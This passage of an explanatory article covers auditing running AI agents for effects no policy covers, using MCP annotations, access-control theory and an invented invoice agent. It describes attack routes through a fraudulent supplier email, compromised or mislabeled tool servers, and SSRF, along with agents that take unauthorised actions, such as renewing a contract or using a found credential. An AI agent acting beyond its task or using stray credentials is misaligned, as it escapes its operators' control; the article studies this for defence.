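# Auditing a running AI agent: finding unclassified capabilities and permissive defaults

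## What is being audited: agents, tools, policies and defaults

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. Firms use agents to answer customers, write software and process paperwork, which requires access to systems such as a mailbox or a ledger. An agent's operators usually decide explicitly about part of this access. The rest comes with the software they connect, and a default setting determines what happens when the agent uses it.

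Auditing a running agent means looking for capabilities that no rule covers. A capability is an effect the agent can bring about in its current deployment, whether or not it ever has. The auditor lists these capabilities and compares them with the rules the operators have put in force. Much of the work is reading configuration files and logs, and most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security.

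### The parts of an agent and the rules around it

The model only produces text. The host is the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls, such as a coding assistant on a laptop or a program on a company's server. The host gives the model a task and descriptions of the available tools. The model then outputs either a final answer or a structured request containing a tool's name and its inputs, such as "send message" with an address and a text. The host carries out the request or passes it on, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until an output contains no request. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies also count memory, outside data sources and planning workflows as part of the system, and warn that every such component gives an attacker another way in.

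A tool is a function that the agent can call. Some tools are narrow, such as one that looks up a supplier by number. The shell is about as broad as tools get, because it runs text commands on a computer with all the rights of the account it runs under. Some tools are built into the host. Others come from tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to hosts, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. When a host connects to an MCP server, it requests the list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and an input format for each. An operator who connects a server for one function therefore normally gets every function on the list, and whoever maintains the server decides what is on it.

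A tool also needs a credential to act in someone's mailbox or ledger, such as a password, key or access token that the other system accepts as proof of permission. The credential can permit far more than the tool was built to do, such as deleting mail when the tool's code only reads it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes static API keys as giving broad access to a service with no finer limits, and as usable by anyone who obtains them. Many operators let the agent use a person's own login instead of giving it separate credentials. The agent then has all of that person's rights, and the logs record its actions under that person's name. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, reports that 53% of engineers record agent actions under their own identities or tokens, according to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle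 to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026).

The policy is the set of enforced rules that determine what happens to an action after the model requests it and before it runs. If the rule is "allow", the host runs the call at once; if it is "deny", the host refuses; and if it is "ask", the host holds the call until a person approves it. Approval works only as long as the person reads what they approve, and NIST warns that agents which ask too often train people to click "allow" by reflex. A prompt instruction telling the model never to delete files is not policy because it is not enforced, so it does not block a deletion the model requests anyway.

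A policy is a finite list of rules, and eventually a request matches none of them. The default is what the system does in that case. A permissive default, which agent software often ships with, lets the action run without asking anyone. A restrictive default refuses the action or holds it for approval.

Least privilege is the security principle that a person or program should hold only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. The six agencies give two everyday examples of breaches: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. An audit has to check separately whether the task needs the access and whether anyone decided to grant it, because the two questions are easy to confuse. An operator may have made a poor but deliberate decision to allow a shell that the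 task does not need. An agent may also depend every day on a harmless lookup tool that no rule mentions, in which case the access is justified but nobody chose to grant it.

Operators tend to believe they follow the principle of least privilege. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey of IT and security leaders, 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said they set agents up with least privilege. Cequence sells protection for agents, so the figures deserve some caution, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 61-point gap between two answers from the same respondents.

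### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a firm runs an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. This example is invented. The agent reads incoming mail, finds the invoices, checks them against the supplier records, enters them in the accounts and prepares the payments. Its 12 declared tools are a shell, which belongs to the host, and 11 tools from three tool servers.

| Where the tool comes from | Tool | Rule in the policy |
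|---|---|---|
| Host | Run a shell command | Allow |
| Email server | Read a message | Allow |
| Email server | Send a message | Ask |
| Email server | Create a forwarding rule | None |
| Accounts server | Look up a supplier | Allow |
| Accounts server | Enter an invoice | Allow |
| Accounts server | Schedule a payment | Ask |
| Accounts server | Change a supplier's bank details | None |
| Files server | Read a file | Allow |
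| Files server | Delete a file | Deny |
| Files server | Save a file | None |
| Files server | Share a file by link | None |

The policy lists eight of the 12 tools, with five under "allow", two under "ask" and one under "deny". It does not list the other four, and the host allows any unlisted tool.

This set-up requires human approval for payments and outgoing mail. Suppose a message arrives that claims to come from a supplier and announces a new bank account. The agent calls the tool for changing bank details, no rule matches, and the host runs the call. Some days later, the clerk who approves payments sees a familiar supplier and a correct amount, and approves. The "ask" rule worked as the firm intended, but the money went to the wrong account because the default had allowed the change of bank details.

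### How an audit differs from a benchmark and from monitoring

A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks in a standard environment and scores the results. The score measures the model's competence, regardless of who uses the model. A good bookkeeping benchmark could show how often the invoice agent's model would enter an invoice correctly, but not that this firm's accounts server also has a tool for changing bank details, or that the firm's policy omits that tool. Two firms can run agents on the same model, with the same score, even though only one agent can move money.

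Monitoring means watching the agent's actions as they happen, so that somebody can step in when one looks wrong. It misses anything the agent could do but has not yet done. If no message about new bank details has ever arrived, even months of perfect monitoring will not reveal that tool. The six agencies recommend both continuous monitoring and regular audits.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "auditing" in a related sense, to mean reconstructing past behaviour from trustworthy evidence. Their example is an enterprise agent that sent an email on someone's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. They argue that a defensible verdict needs five things: the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, the component responsible, and some guarantee that nobody altered the record. If the log lacks a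 field that the rule depends on, such as whether a user gave approval, then compliance is undecidable.

An audit of capabilities examines what the agent could do in the future, and it runs into a different gap, a missing rule. The invoice agent's log may record the change of bank details with every field intact and a cryptographic signature, but there is still no explicit decision to check the change against.

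According to the same paper, inspecting an agent at only one stage is not enough. Before deployment, an inspector can read code and configuration but has no real behaviour to observe. During a run, the inspector can observe and block live actions, but only inside the boundary of the running system. Afterwards, the inspector can gather evidence from many systems but cannot recreate what those systems never recorded. An auditor of a deployed agent has all three kinds of access, at least in principle.

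### Why the design documents are not enough

A firm that builds an agent with care will have a document listing the tools and permissions somebody intended it to have at launch. After that, colleagues connect more tool servers, and the maintainers of existing servers add functions to them. Users answer an approval request with "always allow", and the host may store the answer as a standing rule. Credentials accumulate in places the agent can read. NIST mentions configuration files and logs, and notes that an agent pursuing a goal may find an orphaned credential and use it. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, and an address or instruction saved in this memory can change how the agent uses its tools weeks later.

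The six agencies' guidance describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only once, at initial deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can change contracts and approve payments through it. This triggers no alarm because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step is ordinary. The agencies add that a system that checks permissions only at start-up can keep acting on a permission that is no longer valid, and that an outdated list of permitted actions can let an agent reach resources nobody meant it to have.

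Some agents have no design document. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 43% of organisations had found agents or automated workflows running without security approval or oversight in the past 12 months.

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. An Illumio vice-president, Raghu Nandakumara, interprets the results in the article, so the survey appears to come from Illumio, which sells software for limiting which systems can connect to which. Such a vendor benefits from alarming answers, but the respondents had little reason to understate their own control. If anything, the 49% is probably too high, because it records what people believe about their systems and nobody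 tested the claim. It also covers only the actions agents take, so a firm could truthfully belong to the 49% without knowing what its agents are able to do.

Other answers in the survey suggest how the gap arises. Of the respondents, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Only about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. Nandakumara's explanation is that it is hard to say in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, so organisations plan to tighten the limits once they understand it better, but rarely do.

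He concludes that a firm can start restricting its agents before it has a complete inventory. It should take the agent that touches its most valuable data, list the three or four things that agent has to do, and block everything else. This is sensible advice for a new agent with a narrow job, and it would have closed all four gaps in the invoice agent's policy in an afternoon. It works less well for an agent that has been running for a year, because the people writing the list may not know what the agent now does or which other agents depend on it. They also still need to check that the block covers every route to the same effect.

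### An old practice without an agreed standard

Auditing an agent descends from the access review in computer security, in which an organisation periodically lists every account and its rights, asks the responsible manager whether the holder still needs them, and withdraws those nobody can justify. Organisations do this because people accumulate rights as they change jobs, a problem called entitlement creep. NIST considers the problems with agents largely the same as those identity management has had for decades. It sees one difference in degree, which is that agents work faster than people and try many paths to a goal, so they are more likely to use an excess right that a clerk might never notice.

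Audits of agents have no single agreed standard, unlike access reviews, which have established procedures. This remains true despite the many official publications of 2026. In February, NIST opened an AI Agent Standards Initiative to develop technical standards, as SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported. The six agencies, which include the US cyber security agency CISA, published their guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). Of these publications, the guidance comes closest to the subject. It tells organisations to log changes of identity and privilege, to audit them regularly for drift, and to reconcile the register of approved agents with the agents actually running. But it lists recommended practices without a procedure for carrying them out, and it refers to the "immaturity of relevant standards".

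On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents with agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, but two of the same agencies had already co-written the May guidance. The practices are voluntary and include least-privilege access and independent external auditors. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and secondarily for deployers. On 27 October, NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity, under which every agent should have its own identity and only minimal, temporary and revocable access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and its final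 practice guide is still to come. For now, two competent auditors can both follow the rules and still produce different lists for the same agent.

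## What it means to say that an agent can do something

Three people at a firm may give three different answers when an auditor asks what their agent can do. The developer lists its tools, the security officer reads out the policy, and the clerk who works with the agent describes what it did last week. "Can do" has at least five meanings, and an audit has to keep them apart:

- A tool is declared if it appears on the list that the host gives the model.
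- An action is permitted if the policy lets it run, either at once or after approval.
- An effect is within reach if the agent's tools, credentials and surroundings offer some route to it, leaving the policy aside.
- The model is competent if it has the skill to take that route.
- An effect is observed if a log or a witness shows that the agent has produced it.

The definition of reach excludes the policy so that the auditor can compare reach with policy. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, makes a similar distinction. An agent's "reachable surface" is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and where it can send things. Its "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible with the controls in force.

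### Five meanings that come apart

Each of the five can be true without the next one on the list being true. For example, a tool can be declared but not permitted. In *Agentao* (2026), a design for a host, a tool that writes files stays registered in read-only mode, but the host refuses calls to it. Likewise, the invoice agent's tool for deleting files is on the model's tool list, but the policy denies it.

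An agent may be unable to do something it is permitted to do. The firm's policy allows the agent to enter an invoice, but if the token for the accounts server expired last night, the server rejects every attempt. The rule still matters to an auditor, because the agent can enter invoices again as soon as somebody renews the token.

An effect within reach may be beyond the model's competence. Suppose the accounts database has a flaw that a skilled attacker could exploit from the machine where the agent's shell runs. Rewriting the ledger is then within reach, even if the model cannot write the attack. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". That definition suits a benchmark, but "reliably" is too strict for an audit. A model that succeeds at a harmful action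 in 1% of attempts is unreliable, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

A model may be able to do something it has never done. The day before the fraudulent message arrived, the invoice agent was already able to change a supplier's bank details, but its log contained no such change.

An effect recorded in last month's log may be out of reach today because somebody has withdrawn the credential. An agent may also be able to produce an effect without a declared tool for it. For example, the firm denies the agent the tool for deleting files but allows the shell. If the shell's account can write to the same storage, the agent can still delete a file with a one-line command.

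### Permission and authority

Computer security has distinguished permissions from authority for decades. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines permissions as determining "what actions an individual program may perform on objects it can directly access". Authority covers the "effects a program may cause on objects it can access", whether directly by permission or through "permitted interactions with other programs".

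In one example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. Alice is also allowed to talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file, although he has no recorded permission to do so and nobody has broken a rule. His authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour, so a list of his own permissions would not reveal it.

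An agent's policy lists its permissions, but what the agent can do is much closer to authority. Suppose the invoice firm also has an old program that runs every night and pays whatever it finds in a certain folder. The agent may save files, and this folder is on the files server. By saving a file there, the agent can make a payment without calling the payment tool, and the clerk who approves payments won't see it.

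*AuthorityLens* (2026) applies the idea to systems of agents and examines which combinations of people and programs can produce an outcome. Its central concept is a minimal sufficient coalition, a group that can produce the outcome but could not do so without every one of its members. The agent can pay through the folder without the clerk because the nightly program runs automatically, although the firm believes that a payment requires both the agent and the clerk. On this account, a safeguard changes authority only if it changes which combinations can produce the outcome. The approval rule on the payment tool does not remove the combination that excludes the clerk.

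Miller and Shapiro also explain why programs tend to have so much authority. When a user types a command to copy one file to another, the copying program receives only two names. It must be able to open any file the user might name, so it runs with all the user's access to files. If the user's shell opened the two files first and passed them to the program, the program would need no other access. Agents are usually in the same position as the copying program. An instruction such as "process today's invoices" only describes the invoices, so the agent needs access to the whole mailbox to find them. Attaching the invoices to the task would reduce that need.

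The distinction also shows that the principle of least privilege is ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro note that it could mean least permission or least authority, and that the two differ enormously. An operator can minimize an agent's permissions and still leave it with a great deal of authority through a shared folder.

### Affordances and capabilities

Miller and Shapiro were writing about ordinary programs, whose skill is not in question. For AI systems, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, separate what a system has learned from what its surroundings let it do. They define affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system". Internet access is one example. They then distinguish three sets of potential behaviours:

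- Absolute capabilities are those the system could exhibit "given any hypothetical set of available affordances".
- Contextual capabilities are those it could exhibit "right now given its current set of available affordances".
- Reachable capabilities add "all the affordances the system could eventually make available from its current environmental context".

A chatbot saved in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse, but it has no contextual capabilities until somebody loads it. In the paper's example of a reachable capability, a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. It can find and use a calculator page, so six-digit addition is reachable although it is not contextual. The paper also separates capabilities from propensities, which are a system's tendencies to do one thing over another. A model that usually refuses harmful requests can still have the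 capability to fulfil them.

For an auditor, an agent's reach resembles what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities, but leaves out the model's skill. It includes access the agent could still obtain, such as an account whose password is in a file the agent can read. It is hard to decide where reach ends. Sharkey and colleagues consider a system that persuades its developers to give it internet access, and if that counts, almost anything is reachable for a sufficiently persuasive model. OpenAI's guide offers a workable limit in its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. An auditor can follow every route until a person or a separate system has to decide, and record that the effect depends on that decision.

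Other authors use the same words differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses "affordances" for a system's components and "capabilities" for actions such as executing code or altering permissions. It recommends analysing capabilities because they are a more holistic unit than specific tools. For example, one tool server for a code-hosting site can both read proposed changes and commit new code. The advice is sound for an audit whatever the vocabulary, because approving "the GitHub server" does little to establish which of these actions the agent may take.

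### Whether anyone can compute the answer

Reach is hardest to determine when the agent can change rights as well as use them. An agent that administers cloud accounts may be able to create an account, give it access and work through it. The auditor wants to know whether any sequence of allowed steps could give the agent a right it should never have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every system.

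Their model is a table with a row for each active party, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each thing a party might access. Each cell lists the rights the party has over the thing. A finite set of commands changes the table. A command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, performs a fixed series of steps. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a party or a thing. A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that did not contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leaks it.

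The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each square of the tape by a party that owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. Each party has a right over itself that stands for the symbol on its square. The party whose square the machine is reading also has a right over itself that stands for the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some of these rights and enters others, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new party. The right for the machine's final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide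 safety for every table and set of commands.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected two errors in the original paper that did not affect its main theorem. They also proved the theorem for the narrower question of whether a particular party can gain a particular right over a particular thing, which is closer to what an auditor would ask.

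The difficulty comes from the freedom to design the commands. The take-grant model fixes them in advance. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes it as a graph in which an arrow from one point to another carries the rights the first has over the second. Besides "read" and "write", the model has two special rights, "take" and "grant". Alice can acquire any right Bob holds if she has "take" over him, and she can give him any right of her own if she has "grant" over him. Two further rules let a party create new points and give up rights.

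Under these rules, finding out whether Alice can ever get a right over a file means searching for a path. Somebody must already hold the right, and a chain of take and grant arrows, arranged in one of a few patterns, must connect that holder to Alice. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, even though parties can create new points without limit. The model fits a common problem with agents quite well, because an agent that can read a file of passwords has something like a "take" right over every account in it.

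Harrison and colleagues wrote that their 1976 theorem does not prevent anyone from deciding safety for a particular system, and a deployed agent is one such system. The theorem shows only that somebody can design rules for which safety is undecidable. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread it as saying that safety is never decidable. If no command can create anything, safety is always decidable, though the computation may be impractically long. Many agents are simpler still. They have a fixed set of tools and credentials and cannot grant rights, so their table of rights does not change during a run.

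A designer can also choose rules that make the analysis easier. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed system for running agents, an agent that delegates work can pass on some or all of its own rights, but no others. Bishop reports that safety is decidable in a class of systems with a similar restriction, if the rules also forbid cycles in which one type of party creates another that can create the first.

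The theorem means that a scanner cannot give an exact yes or no for every possible arrangement of agents, accounts and rules. It can still be useful if it gives what Miller and Shapiro describe as a conservative bound, which is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The auditor can then rule out every effect marked "no" and have somebody examine those marked "maybe".

In practice, ignorance is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. All these results assume that the analyst has the complete table and every command. An auditor of a real agent often has neither, since other companies run some of the tool servers and nobody may remember the nightly payment program. Rights also describe only part of what an agent can do. Bishop distinguishes the transfer of rights from the transfer of information, as when somebody shows a document to a person who isn't allowed to read it. An agent that summarises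 a confidential contract in an email also transfers information without changing any rights. Bishop's model assumes that every possible transfer of information has happened, and an audit can sensibly do the same.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the invoice agent runs on the clerk's computer, under the clerk's account, and the computer has a browser profile that is still logged in to the firm's bank. The agent has never opened that profile, no declared tool mentions the bank, and the policy has no rule about the bank. The agent can still reach the bank account if its shell can start the browser with that profile. OpenAI's guide counts the credentials and resources an agent's runtime can access as part of its reachable surface, and does not require that the agent has used them.

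What the agent can do with the account depends on the bank. With a valid session, the agent can read the statements, but it cannot complete a transfer alone if the bank asks for confirmation on the clerk's phone each time. An inventory entry labeled only "bank account" would hide this difference, so the auditor should list reading statements and transferring money as separate effects.

OpenAI's own example is harder because every component works as intended. An invoice agent notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the limits, but OpenAI argues that the renewal should fall outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences. In the guide's comparison, an employee would recognise a new commitment and escalate it, and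 conventional software would stop because its rules do not cover renewals, but the agent may infer that renewing supports its task and try to pay.

The renewal can satisfy all five meanings of "can do" even though nobody authorised it. *Agent libOS* makes the same distinction: a capability in that system determines whether a program may request an operation, not whether the operation belongs to the current task. A task's boundaries are usually stated only in ordinary language, and *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within what their users have authorised, points out that such instructions are ambiguous. Two runs can end in the same harmless result although only one stayed within its instructions, and a test that scores only the outcome cannot distinguish them. The firm might likewise never have noticed the renewal if it had been cheap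 and useful.

The firm had allowed payments to this vendor up to this amount, but the people who set the limit were thinking of bills for things the firm had already agreed to buy. Paying a bill and entering into a contract are different effects, even when the agent produces both with the same call to the same tool. An inventory organised by tool would list both on one line with a rule beside it, while an inventory organised by effect would list them separately and show that the firm has made no decision about new contracts, which makes that capability unclassified. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval for a new commitment.

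Writing "you only pay existing invoices" into the prompt would help less, because nothing enforces a prompt. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's technical capability, assigned role and operational authority. A model with the role of research analyst may still be able to construct a valid order to a broker.

A model upgrade can expand what an agent is able to do even when its configuration appears unchanged. The firm replaces the model behind its invoice agent with a better one and leaves every tool, credential and rule alone. The new model can write an attack on the flawed accounts database, which the old one could not do. Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent dimensions and argue that an increase in either calls for more auditing.

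The agent's reach is the same after the upgrade. If the first auditor had left the database attack off the inventory because the model was too weak, the inventory would now be wrong, and nobody would have been prompted to correct it because no permission had changed. It is safer to list the effect and record the model's name and competence beside it. After an upgrade, the auditor can reassess competence without searching for every route again.

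### The case for auditing reach

These cases support an argument for auditing what an agent can reach instead of what it has done. It has four premises:

1. The purpose of the audit is to find effects that need a decision before they occur, because some of them are hard or impossible to reverse.
2. A log contains only the effects that the agent has already produced, in response to the inputs it has received.
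3. Future inputs will differ from past ones, and outsiders write some of them.
4. An auditor can find routes to an effect without waiting for the agent to take them, by examining configuration, code and credentials.

The premises about logs and inputs imply that a clean log is weak evidence about the future. If an agent has completed 3,000 independent runs without producing a certain effect, the effect's true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that estimate assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and a fraudster who writes to the invoice agent is trying to make them different. Testing the model has a similar limit. Sharkey and colleagues note that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one.

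The premise about finding routes in advance is the weakest. Auditors overlook routes, and a log sometimes contains one that nobody had thought of. An auditor should therefore also read the logs and add any missing routes to the inventory.

A more serious objection is that reach includes far too much. A shell can run an enormous number of commands, nearly all of them irrelevant to invoices. Miller and Shapiro observe that on an ordinary computer even a game of Solitaire runs with all the user's authority, so it could search the user's email and sell what it finds, yet nobody audits it. An inventory that treated all these possibilities alike would be thousands of lines long, and the operator would approve it without reading it.

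It is much harder, however, to narrow down what an agent will do, out of everything it could do, than it is for Solitaire. Solitaire runs fixed code, which a programmer can inspect to put a much tighter bound on what the program will do. A language model's actions depend on whatever text it receives, and no inspection of the model yet gives a comparable bound.

The length of the list is still a problem, but the auditor can manage it by grouping and ranking the entries. Thousands of shell commands reduce to a few dozen effects, such as deleting shared files or sending data outside the firm. The auditor can then rank these effects by how much harm they would do, how hard they would be to reverse, and how easily the model could produce them. OpenAI's guide recommends prioritising deployments by potential impact, and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* proposes more scrutiny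 for systems with riskier capabilities. Both rank whole systems, but the same reasoning applies to the effects within one.

For the invoice agent, changing a supplier's bank details belongs at the top of the list because the model can do it easily and it would be expensive for the firm. Creating a forwarding rule that copies all incoming mail to an outsider ranks just below. Saving a file would normally rank low, but saving to the folder used by the nightly payment program ranks higher. The attack on the accounts database is severe but unlikely with the old model. It should still rank well above the harmless effects, because severity is usually easier to judge than the model's competence and changes less often. Nobody will write a separate rule for every effect near the bottom, so in practice the default applies to them.

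## When a capability counts as unclassified, and how often that happens

An unclassified capability is an effect that the agent can produce but about which nobody has made an explicit policy decision. An effect does not count if an operator looked at it, judged it harmless and deliberately left it to the default. Often, though, an effect is left to the default because nobody has looked at it, in which case it is unclassified.

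A decision is explicit if someone with the authority to make it considered the effect, chose what should happen, and left evidence that an auditor can find. The best evidence is a rule that names the effect. A dated note also works, such as one recording that the firm reviewed its lookup tools in March and left them to the default. A rule that only happens to match the effect is weaker evidence. For example, if an operator allowed everything on the accounts server in January and the server's maintainer added a refund function in June, the rule matches refunds, but the operator could not have considered them when writing the rule.

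Classifying a capability doesn't make it safe, since a firm can deliberately allow a risky tool. A tool that nobody has considered is unclassified, but it is harmless as long as a restrictive default blocks it.

### Four ways to miss a decision

Operators seldom read a tool's code before they write a rule for it. They rely on its name, its description and any labels that the tool server attaches, such as "read-only". MCP calls these labels annotations. Some hosts also act on the labels directly, for example by running read-only tools without asking. A fault in this information can therefore leave a gap in the policy, and it takes four forms:

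- The tool has no label. The invoice firm's email server attaches none to the tool for creating forwarding rules, so a rule about labels has nothing to match.
- A protocol default filled in the label. The accounts server leaves open whether changing bank details is destructive. MCP treats a missing value as "destructive", and the host displays that word as though somebody had assessed the tool.
- The description omits something the code does. The firm's tool for saving a file also overwrites any existing file of the same name, which its description does not mention.
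- The label is too coarse, because the effect depends on the arguments, which are the inputs that the model supplies with each call.

An unlabelled tool can fall under either of the first two headings, depending on whether the host fills in missing values. The auditor can tell which applies by reading the server's original reply to the tool-list request, which shows only the values the server set.

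*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real tool whose effect depends on its argument. The tool is part of a server called Markdownify, and its whole description is "Convert a webpage to markdown". It can fetch a public news site, but if given an address inside the server's network, it can also fetch an internal page that an outsider could not open. A contributor added a check that rejects private addresses, but a user later pointed out that attackers could still get around it. The labels "read-only" and "deals with the outside world" would be accurate for the tool, but they don't distinguish the news site, which most operators would want to allow, from the internal page, which they would want to deny.

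The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no label for a single call. The group that works on MCP annotations lists as an open question whether the protocol should have labels that change between calls.

### Coverage of the invoice agent's policy

Coverage is the number of effects with an explicit decision divided by the number of effects in the inventory. The invoice firm's policy has rules for eight of the 12 declared tools. If each tool counts as one effect, coverage is 67%.

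The auditor then looks behind the tools that the policy allows and finds three more effects:

- The accounts server's token also permits adding payees, meaning new recipients of payments. The server keeps the token in a file that the shell can read, so the agent could add a payee with a single command.
- The shell can connect to any address on the internet, so the agent can send data out of the firm without using the email tool.
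- The tool for reading a file has an optional argument that returns a web address instead of the text, and anyone with that address can open the file. The separate tool for sharing files makes links that only the firm's own staff can open.

No rule mentions any of these effects. The inventory now has 15 entries but still only eight decisions, so coverage is 8 of 15, or 53%. Coverage fell because the auditor learned more about the agent, while the agent and its policy stayed the same. If the firm also had the nightly payment program or the logged-in bank session, the auditor would add those and coverage would fall further.

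The coverage percentage is easy to misuse. An auditor who splits "send data out" into uploading a file, posting to a website and opening a remote connection adds two entries and lowers coverage without finding anything new. Every entry also counts equally, so a rule for a harmless lookup raises coverage as much as a rule for changing bank details. Coverage is reasonable for comparing two audits of the same agent if both divide up effects the same way. The list of the seven undecided effects is more useful to the operator than the percentage.

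### Whether allowing a tool allows everything it does

The firm could object that it did allow the shell, that everybody knows a shell can use the network, and that a rule for a tool covers all of the tool's effects. This objection has some merit, because nobody writes a separate rule for each consequence of entering an invoice, such as a changed total in the monthly report, and a manager who delegates a job does not approve every step of it.

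But if the three new effects count as decided, finding them oddly raises coverage to 11 of 15, or 73%. Every hidden effect found behind an allowed tool would raise the score, and a shell could have hundreds. The opposite view, that a rule decides only what it names, is no better, because coverage would fall towards zero as the auditor found more of the shell's effects, and the firm could never write enough rules to catch up.

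An auditor can treat a capability as unclassified if the person who wrote the "allow" rule could not have expected the effect from what they knew about the tool at the time. The auditor can often ask them. Adding payees is clearly unclassified, because someone who allows a supplier lookup is not thinking about what else the token permits. Making a file public is probably unclassified too. The argument for it appears in the tool's input format, but someone approving a tool for reading files has little reason to look there for a way to publish them.

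The shell is the hardest of the three to judge. Anyone familiar with shells would expect it to have network access, but the firm requires approval for every outgoing email, so it probably didn't mean to let the agent send anything else out unsupervised. When two rules suggest different answers like this, it is safer to record the effect as undecided and ask the firm to choose. If the auditor is wrong, the firm has answered one unnecessary question, whereas wrongly recording the effect as decided would leave the agent able to send data out unsupervised.

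### The four MCP annotations

MCP has had annotations since its March 2025 revision. Four of them describe a tool's behaviour (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Each is a yes-or-no hint with a default value that applies when a server does not set it.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Value if the server sets none | What a host might do when it is "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False | Skip the approval request |
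| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes can destroy something, instead of only adding to it | True | Warn before running the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Treat the result as possibly hostile text |

A tool without annotations counts as one that may change things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. MCP's designers deliberately chose these cautious defaults. They also made annotations optional to keep servers easy to write, so many servers have none.

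The cautious defaults protect an operator only if the host applies them, and according to the blog post, hosts vary in how strictly they do. Even when a host applies them strictly, a default value gives no information about the tool. If the accounts server set no annotations, a strict host would treat both looking up a supplier and changing a supplier's bank details as destructive. This would add to the needless approval requests that lead people to approve by reflex.

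A label can also be false. A malicious server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a careless developer could do the same by mistake. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification therefore requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the annotations were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a host could make of a label it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the discussion, argued that hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. In the final version, every annotation is a hint, and each host decides how much weight to give it.

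According to the Model Context Protocol post, most hosts treat installing a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinction. If an operator installs a server for one lookup tool, and the host runs read-only tools without asking, the labels chosen by the server's author determine which of its other tools run without approval. The operator may never have seen those labels, because as of March 2026 no MCP host displayed them in its approval requests or let users filter tools by them.

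The official Model Context Protocol reference for programmers is stricter than the specification. It states that hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. That is right for labels that relax a control, such as "read-only", but it seems too strict for warnings. If an untrusted server marks one of its tools as destructive, acting on that label wastes at most a few seconds of someone's time.

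Even an accurate label describes a tool in isolation, so it cannot cover a capability that arises only from combining tools. "Destructive" is also not always the same as "irreversible". Developers have proposed richer labels, including some for trust and sensitive data, but the protocol's newest revision does not change the existing four. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the July changes, has no entry about them.

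### How many tools carry annotations

Three studies from 2026 counted annotations, and the share of tools without any ranges from 26% to 82%.

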